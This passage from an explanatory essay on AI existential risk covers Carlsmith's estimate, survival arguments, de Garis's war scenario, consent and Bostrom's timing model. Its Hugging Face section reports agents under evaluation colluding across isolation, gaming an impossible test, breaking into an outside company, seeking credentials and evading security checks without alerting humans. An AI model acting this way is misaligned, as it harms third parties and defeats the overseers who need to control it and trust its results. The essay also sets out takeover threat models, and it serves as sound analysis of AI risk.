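| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying his estimates (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 0.051, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070.

Fast progress in AI affects this result less than views about how hard it is to make these systems safe. Someone now certain that the systems are feasible would replace the 65 per cent with 100, raising the total to only about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks training will nearly always make them safe might replace the 40 per cent with 5, for a total of 0.6 per cent. Someone who thinks training will almost certainly fail might use 95 per cent instead, for a total of about 12 per cent. If they are just as pessimistic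 about people's ability to contain the damage, the total is about 29 per cent.

Carlsmith had little confidence in his figure. When he tried low and high values for every claim, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the separate claims, but modest changes would be enough, such as raising both of the 40 per cent estimates to 57.

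This method may understate the risk. People may set the probabilities of later claims too low because it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. They may also be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, which would make the same argument look less likely when it is divided into more steps. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because catastrophe could also happen in ways that don't fit all six claims.

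He also had doubts in the other direction, because he thought detailed pictures of the future generally turn out to be wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The 5 per cent is best read as a record of one careful person's uncertainty. On his numbers, most of that uncertainty was about whether developers could keep such systems from seeking power and whether people could stop the ones that did.

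### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

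The agents were working on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve as intended because of a mistake in the test. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

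As METR understands it, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents got their answers, so they could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

METR describes no wish among the agents to hurt Hugging Face or its staff. The company had something they thought might be useful. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed another agent's idea of emailing the owner of a non-public dataset to ask for access, because it saw this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting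 a human, but none did.

In terms of the dam and the village, these agents seem to have had a small positive *w* rather than zero. Their training had evidently taught them much about human ethics, and some of it affected their behaviour, but they usually put the task first. This gives some support both to people who think models absorb human values and to Yudkowsky and Soares. However, the agents' written reasoning may not fully explain why they acted as they did.

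The case also gives partial support to instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials, which could help with many tasks. The evidence on self-preservation was mixed, since several agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer, including one that did so reluctantly because it still had a very large budget left. Bostrom anticipated something like this in 2012, when he wrote that software agents that can make exact copies of themselves might care less about preserving any one copy than about preserving their goals.

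The people who ran the test had made it riskier than normal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and that the main one was an internal research model. The models were also only trying to pass a test. Some tried to trick automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. Many stopped running on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. People could therefore still stop these agents, whereas the argument says they could not stop a superintelligence. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

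Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the attack much more alarming than she had expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compared it with the typical publicly documented case of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass or looked at an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. She thought the attack was "more than 50% of the way" from such cases to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, leading agents would be able to set up their own hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring later, more capable models into it until they controlled the company.

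It is hard to interpret "50% of the way" because nobody knows how long the rest of the way is. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. That may well be accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, because the argument about an indifferent superintelligence requires no motive beyond trying very hard to complete a task. The argument also requires a system that people can't stop, which the Hugging Face case doesn't provide.

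### Which premises specialists dispute

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI specialists, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. The survey defined AGI as a system that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. For five of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed, followed by each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

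| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
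| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups came closest to agreeing on the claim about self-preservation. Gallow spends most of his paper attacking a more general form of it. The groups disagreed most about the claim that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Safety researchers rejected it almost unanimously, while academics and people in industry were close to the middle of the scale. Carlsmith was also very unsure about human resistance, which is roughly the same issue. The groups also disagreed a great deal about whether AGI was close and whether current methods could produce it, but they answered before the progress of 2026, so their answers may be out of date.

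None of the nine statements directly addressed whether a future AI's goals would give any weight to human welfare. The closest was the one about tools, but a person could easily reject it and still expect AI systems to have benevolent goals. The survey is therefore little evidence of how many specialists accept the premise about indifference.

The sample was also small, and only about 10 per cent of those invited took part. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of it, or at most about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their averages could be quite different in a larger sample.

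Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21 per cent of the specialists said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those familiar with it, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of those who were not. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could have come before the reading. Field also gave each specialist one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Specialists who disagree may have different ideas of what AI is. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who doubted at least one of the premises.

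## Whether an indifferent superintelligence might spare people

Even if a superintelligence could overpower humanity, wanted more resources and gave human welfare no weight, some people might survive. People can overpower ants, but ants are still abundant. Those who expect people to survive also argue that a superintelligence might find people worth trading with, that it might care about them very slightly, or that people, unlike ants, can design the stronger party's mind. The last two arguments slightly relax the assumption of complete indifference.

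### The survival of ants

People have never tried to exterminate ants, and they have no dealings with most sea creatures. Perhaps a superintelligence would ignore people in the same way, so that some would die where it built things but most would carry on living.

But being ignored is only safe for creatures whose home nobody else wants. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, died out in the 1940s after the city had spread over the dunes, even though nobody had anything against it. There are also more than 10,000 species of ants, spread across every continent except Antarctica, so people could wipe out several of them and still think that ants were doing well. Humanity is more like the butterfly because it is one species on one planet.

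The hope that an indifferent superintelligence would spare people depends on its projects staying local. An AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody would be harmless. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers that its makers would call it a failure and build another one. If there are many superintelligences, only one has to try to take everything within reach for people to be in danger. The argument is persuasive that companies will pay for a machine that works hard. It is less persuasive that such a machine would seek resources without limit, since no customer is asking for one that uses all of the Sun's energy.

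If the AI's appetite had no limit, people couldn't count on being spared because they had little it wanted. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI could take both the Sun's energy and the Earth's, as long as it got more energy out of Earth's living things than it spent collecting them. The gain would be tiny, since living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twentieth of a millisecond. But a young AI wouldn't have captured the Sun's energy yet, and Soares thinks even a small head start could be worth having.

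The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied below Soares's essay, thought it more likely that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate.

### Trading with a superintelligence

Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for people, contrary to the usual assumption that we don't trade with them because they have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue to small cracks or chase other insects off crops. By her estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that, it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. This estimate is shaky, because the ants would eat at least 40 times the weight of the crumbs they removed. But the inside of a pipe is much harder for a person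 to clean than a cafeteria floor, so some work would probably still be worth giving to ants.

Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't talk to them. If people could explain even one deal to ants, such as a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. People would be much better placed than ants in this respect, because an AI could talk to them. She concedes that people may still be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

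The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to help even the less productive party in a trade. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still gets what it wanted, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

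By the same logic, a superintelligence that was better than people at every job could still gain by leaving some of the jobs to them. But the result assumes that Sylvania goes on existing and that Freedonia can't take its land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it. The result also doesn't guarantee that people could earn a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that it covers who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

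The economist Noah Smith, whose optimism about human work set off much of this debate, claims less than his critics suppose. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he says it is possible, not certain, that people will always have well-paid work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes that he allows for an exception when people and AI compete for something scarce, such as energy, which is the case that matters here. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people won't be replaced as horses were, partly because people will control the wealth that AI creates. That may be a fair forecast about AI systems that people own, but it assumes that no AI has taken over.

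A rough rule covers all these cases. Trade protects people from an indifferent AI as long as

cost of keeping people < cost of replacing what they provide + cost of getting rid of them.

An AI that kept people would give up the land and energy they use and risk the trouble they might cause. Bees do well among people because people have no easy substitute for them as pollinators. Cows are safe as a species for a similar reason, though Soares notes that their numbers might collapse if laboratories learned to grow good meat. He expects a capable enough AI to replace people in the same way, by taking them apart and making a better trading partner from the atoms. An AI that still needed people to mine copper and repair its data centres would have good reason to keep them, but that reason would weaken as it built robots to do the work.

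Some people find more general comfort in nature, where powerful creatures often cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Swimmers move away from jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them. On this view, greater power makes it easier to avoid a nuisance as well as to destroy it, so we can't tell from power alone which a superintelligence would choose.

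Some species do avoid or ignore each other, but avoidance requires somewhere else to go, and an AI that wanted all the available energy would have nowhere. Most species that ignore each other don't want the same things. An AI that could make a deal with people also might not make one. A comment on *Comparative advantage and AI* suggests that people might wipe out mosquitoes even if they could trade with them, because killing them would be quicker.

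How hard it would be for an AI to get rid of people depends on how much more capable it is than they are. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one person doubted that killing people would ever be effortless, since they would fight back. Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anybody knew there was a fight. If both sides are right about the AI they have in mind, trade would work best with an AI only slightly stronger than humanity and worst with a true superintelligence.

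But keeping people would also become less of a burden. Soares worries that humanity could build a rival superintelligence, and thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them all. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that the AI would have the resources for several superintelligent police officers per human. For a sufficiently powerful AI, then, both sides of the rule come close to zero, and a very weak preference could decide whether it spares people.

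### How much care would be enough

Sparing people would cost a superintelligence remarkably little. The Earth is a disc of radius *r* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres as seen from the Sun, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres by the time it arrives. The Earth therefore catches

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that much.

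Yudkowsky doesn't find this reassuring. He applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, and gets $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would never miss it. Several commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* thought this was a poor example. One noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times that amount. Another suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over your small company and turns it into a giant one, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 a year it used to earn.

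Yudkowsky was attacking a narrower claim than these critics assumed, namely that people are safe because the solar system is large. He is right that its size does almost nothing to protect them. Their safety depends on whether the AI wants to spare anyone, so his essay doesn't answer people who think it might want to a little.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month or so, because it would have to expand more carefully to keep the Earth liveable. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He argued that minds with messy preferences tend to care slightly about all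 sorts of things, and he knew of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all about the civilisation that made it.

How little an AI could care about people and still spare them depends on what sparing them involves. If it set aside a billionth of the Sun's output for people, that would be about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A trillionth would be less than a four-hundredth of that sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. A trillionth would therefore be plenty to keep everybody alive in some kind of enclosure, even allowing for the energy lost in growing food, but not enough to leave the planet as it is.

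These figures may be too low for an AI in a hurry, or too high for one that expects to own many stars. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun also holds the vast majority of the mass within about four light years, which an AI might want for building computers. In that case, leaving a gap in the collectors wouldn't be enough. The AI could light the Earth artificially for about the same energy, but this would take some extra effort.

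Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved copy and dispose of the originals, which he counts as killing us. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might re-engineer it so that wild animals no longer suffered. This is a real risk if the AI likes having humanlike things around, but an AI that cares about what existing people want can ask them, and most would decline to be replaced.

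A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* pointed out that models learn from the writing of people ranging from Buddha to Stalin, all of whom cared about somebody. So even if an AI picks up a little human kindness, we don't know who would benefit from it. Another commenter on the sunlight essay asked why an AI that could have a trillionth of a preference for protecting the weak couldn't also have a trillionth of a preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano had allowed for this possibility, arguing that when killing people gains the AI almost nothing, a faint wish for them to live or die will usually matter more than the resources.

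In the example of the village in the valley, the AI builds its dam wherever G + wH is highest. Christiano claims that G differs so little between sites that the sign of w almost entirely determines where it builds. He and Soares disagree about how often training would produce a w that was positive, stable and applied to the right beings. Neither has much evidence. Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has studied, do care a little about weaker creatures, but they are only one example. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have a small positive w, but nobody knows whether it would persist in a system that no one could correct.

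### Ants that design people

Comparing humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of ants among people seems to leave out humanity's greatest advantage, which is that people get to shape AI. Ants had no influence on how human minds developed. If they had, they might have made people find ants as lovable as puppies, and people would then take care not to step on them.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Conitzer imagines seven worlds in which ants have somehow made humans serve them. In each world, a human describes the result in a short memoir. Conitzer assumes that the ants' method works, so the humans do what they are told, and asks whether the ants could have given good instructions.

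| What the ants specify | What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|---|
| A set of useful tasks | Build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study the world | A disease nobody understands destroys many colonies |
| Satisfaction from killing anteaters | Farm anteaters and drop them beside nests, for the pleasure of killing them | Anteaters sometimes eat a lot of them first |
| The same tasks, with study allowed in spare time | Identify the fungus that causes the disease, then go back to the usual tasks | Many colonies collapse |
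| Information only, with no direct action | Report where food and predators are, but can't explain infection | The fungus kills them |
| Only actions that ants would recognise | Lead infected ants away, but can't develop an antifungal | Many colonies collapse |
| The ant hill as sacred, with almost anything else allowed | Fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting it | They are well protected, but can never leave Earth |
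| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | Set up a council to argue about what that is | Some travel at close to the speed of light, in case they would have liked it |

The ants can specify things they have concepts for, such as bridges, predators and the ant hill. They can't ask for an antifungal or forbid an anteater farm, because they don't know that either could exist and nobody could explain it to them. The last approach tries to avoid this problem by having the humans work out what ants would want. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood space travel would be very unlike a real ant. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

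The memoirs are less gloomy about survival, though, than they look. In most of the worlds where colonies collapse, the fungus kills the ants and presumably would have done so without humans, whose fault is failing to help. Conitzer thinks only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if there were no humans, and even there some land remains for the colonies. None of his humans exterminates the ants. "Don't wipe us out" seems a much easier instruction to get right than "give us the best possible future", and a species that mainly wanted to stay alive might accept the sacred ant hill.

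Conitzer's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the method works. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main danger is that engineers can't reliably put any chosen goal into a machine, in which case the quality of the instructions hardly matters. Conitzer sets that problem aside to show that another would remain. He also admits that the analogy is imperfect, because people create AI themselves and the systems that most alignment researchers have in mind may be much closer to people than people are to ants. An AI only somewhat more intelligent than us could explain its plans, and with effort we could understand enough to object.

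He is less sure that this would hold for a much greater intelligence, given how poorly people still grasp quantum physics after a century. He suggests that aligning such a system really well might be "philosophy-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could also solve all the other problems of philosophy. He doesn't see this as a reason to give up, because computer scientists often find decent approximate solutions to problems they can't solve exactly. People could also take a long time, if they avoided a race, or get help from advanced but not yet superhuman AI.

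### Extinction and loss of control

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, while others in the discussion were closer to certain. He thought an AI might well kill people for resources out of complete indifference, but he considered other causes more likely. To win a war against each other, AI systems might seize resources that people need. A weak AI might kill large numbers of people because it had no easier way to defeat them. Or an AI might have a specific goal that was incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

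Another commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, and a two-thirds chance that, if it killed that many, it would kill everyone. Together, these put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three. The commenter later cut the first figure to roughly 20 per cent, which would lower the chance of extinction to about 13 per cent if the two-thirds still held. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts large numbers of deaths but calls literal extinction unlikely. All of these estimates are guesses, and one new idea about how AI systems form preferences could change them a lot.

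The fact that ants survive human indifference does little to lower the odds of human extinction. It mainly changes the imagined cause from deliberate killing to loss of habitat. Trade could lower the odds while an AI still needed people or had reason to fear them, but much of that protection would disappear as the AI grew stronger. A small amount of care for people could lower the odds substantially, because sparing them would take so little of the AI's resources. It would do almost nothing to keep people in charge, since an AI could give them a billionth of its resources and still make every important decision itself. Of the four possibilities, only success in designing the AI's goals could prevent both extinction and the loss of human control.

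The small-care argument barely affects Carlsmith's estimate, because the estimate covered permanent disempowerment as well as death. Redwood Research similarly says people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent or 90. Shulman thought the difference mattered a great deal for what people tell the public because, he wrote, most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared exaggerating the risk of death to a climate activist claiming that one missed emissions target would soon kill everybody.

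## The argument for stopping the people who build it

Hugo de Garis, who warned that machines might exterminate people as pests, expected humanity to split into two camps over building them. Cosmists would want to build "artilects" and send them out into the cosmos, and Terrans would want to prevent this for the sake of the Earth. He was already saying this in August 1997, when Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised his interview with Wired. In that early version, the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines, and the Terrans go after them.

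### De Garis's forecast

In his 2008 conference paper, de Garis gave the Terrans six arguments. The main one is that artilects might decide to wipe people out. Artilects would also be too complex to predict, because engineers would have to evolve them rather than design them. By building them anyway, the Cosmists would selfishly risk the Terrans' lives along with their own. The Terrans would have to act early, before the machines became too powerful to resist. The other two arguments are more about revulsion than risk. Terrans would be horrified to see their children turn into something alien, and they would reject "Cyborgs" (people who add artilect parts to their own brains) as little different from artilects.

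He then described how the dispute would lead to war. As household robots get smarter every year, people start to argue about whether to limit their intelligence, and political parties form around the rival positions. Alarm grows into panic, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans seize control of a world government, which he thought would probably exist by the middle of the century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. But the Cosmists have been reading the Terrans' arguments and are already armed, and the resulting war kills billions.

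De Garis got to "billions" by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are very few data points to extrapolate from, and no war in the eighty years since has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

De Garis also usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out. The vote usually split about evenly, or 60/40 one way or the other. These votes are weak evidence of public opinion, because the voters had chosen to come to a talk about artificial brains and had just heard his account of the subject. He gave no head counts, dates or places. In his question, he called the machines "godlike" and mentioned extinction but not how likely it was, and he offered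 no middle option such as waiting.

De Garis thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. But he noticed that most people in his audiences were torn, as he was, between awe at the machines and horror at the war. The even split could therefore reflect indecision, and undecided people are unlikely to start a war.

In 2001 de Garis wrote that failing to create artilects would be a worse tragedy than the extinction of humanity, because a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He still wanted to raise the alarm while humanity could prevent artilects from being built. But he opposed stopping immediately, because he thought for the next thirty years or so brain-like computers would be too useful to give up.

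### The Terran case without the war

The Terrans' reasoning doesn't depend on de Garis's forecast. It goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent machines might wipe people out.
2. The builders impose this risk on people who haven't agreed to it.
3. If people wait until the danger is obvious, they may no longer be able to resist.
4. Therefore, people should stop the builders before then.

The first premise uses the word "might", so even someone who thinks extinction unlikely can accept it. But "might" is too weak to support the conclusion. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) points out that crossing a street carries a tiny risk of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War, yet nobody thinks we should ban it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the risk is large enough to outweigh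 what people would lose by stopping.

The third premise is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes the argument harder to check. If people have to act before the danger is visible, they have to act on poor evidence, and anyone could use the same reasoning to call for action against a danger that doesn't exist. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face reduce this problem because they give people something to examine while they are still in charge. People disagree about whether such warnings will keep coming until the last moment.

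### Why killing the builders doesn't follow

De Garis's Terrans conclude that they should kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. Nothing in the four steps supports this. Governments can stop people from building a machine by passing a law, refusing a licence, closing a data centre or signing a treaty. Laws also ultimately rely on force, but a government that shuts a laboratory after a public debate, and has to answer to a court, acts very differently from an assassin. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, call for a global ban enforced by nations.

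Killing the builders would probably also fail. The knowledge they use is spread across many companies, universities and countries, so others could carry on, perhaps in secret and under military protection. The killings would cause certain deaths to prevent an extinction that is only possible. De Garis himself forecasts that the Terrans' first strike would start a war that kills billions. A war that killed 2 billion of today's 8.2 billion people would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 24 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it took. Carlsmith first estimated the whole risk by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10.

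Self-defence normally covers only an attack that is about to happen and can't be prevented any other way. It therefore wouldn't justify a Terran attacking an engineer whose code might contribute to a disaster years from now. If fear of a future threat were enough, both sides could justify striking first, because the Cosmists also have every reason to fear the Terrans.

### Consent

The second premise doesn't depend on the machines being likely to kill anyone, so it may appeal to people who find the rest far-fetched. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to open and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but he does ask his passengers. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of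 OpenAI, has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

Altman once talked of letting people elect representatives to a governance board, because if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked the public whether it wants their systems. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter hasn't agreed to a superintelligence, though defenders of the companies sometimes argue that people consent by using the products. People who never use a chatbot would also face the same risk.

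Proper consent is harder to define. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. If every person on Earth could block a large engineering project, nobody could build one, and Häggström accepts that this would have prevented much of the progress that made people richer. He instead asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a lot about it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. There is no worldwide election in which people could give it, and many live in countries without free elections.

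People would also have to say how much risk they accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction in return for AI's help against other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

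The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, on 22 October 2025, the same date as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions have to hold, the public could refuse even a superintelligence that scientists believed was safe. The statement doesn't define "strong", say which public it means, or specify whether people would answer through a vote or a poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as saying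 that no AI developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had, although the people it polled were Americans.

The blogger thezvi signed the statement and collected early objections to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A commenter on the post asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, has ever met the two conditions. Probably few have, but hardly anyone thought television might kill people who didn't use it. It seems fair to apply a stricter test to a technology that some of its own makers say could kill everyone.

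Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected most to the safety condition. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply read "never", but he couldn't see how research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. Thezvi answered that nobody could ever strictly prove this, and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, but difficulty in writing a rule is a reason to work on the wording and doesn't show that the aim is wrong.

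Consent can also count against a ban. A woman with a fatal disease might want to take a chance on superintelligence, and nobody has asked her whether she agrees to wait. Putting someone in danger is morally different from failing to give them an untested cure, but people who enforce a ban also prevent others from developing the cure. The consent premise is a strong reason to ask the public, but it doesn't determine what the public should answer.

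### Rivals who would build it anyway

A company or country that stops alone may only let a rival take the lead. De Garis gave his Cosmists a version of this argument, predicting that the American and Chinese defence ministries would never let each other get ahead in intelligent machines. If the rival is less careful, stopping alone could even raise the risk.

This is a strong reply to people who want one laboratory to stop, but a much weaker one to people who want everybody to stop. An indifferent superintelligence built in California would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in Beijing. If both governments believed that, neither would have much to gain by winning the race, though each would still need to check that the other had stopped. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. His main reason, given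 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is that if progress is gradual, governments will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to extrapolate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades. It also lists the treaty's drawbacks: people would go without some benefits of AI, inspections might leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and the treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule. Ball went further and argued that only a global body with almost unchecked power could stop superintelligence. Thezvi doubted this and asked why, even if Ball were right, anyone would choose to build superintelligence at the first opportunity instead.

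### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom, the philosopher whose book did so much to spread the fear, also makes the most detailed case against a long delay, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone will also die, more slowly, if nobody does. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

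His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would die no more often than healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching at once lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Almost all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

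Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if they launch today, *r* the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In this model, waiting is worthwhile only if

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the right-hand side comes to about 19 per cent. With an initial risk of 10 per cent, people should launch immediately, and with 50 per cent they should wait about nine years.

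However, a death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year. The true number, by Bostrom's own count, is about 62 million, because most people alive today are too young to be likely to die this year. His simplification is more reasonable over several decades, as the population ages, but it makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the true death rate, the level of risk at which a short wait becomes worthwhile falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

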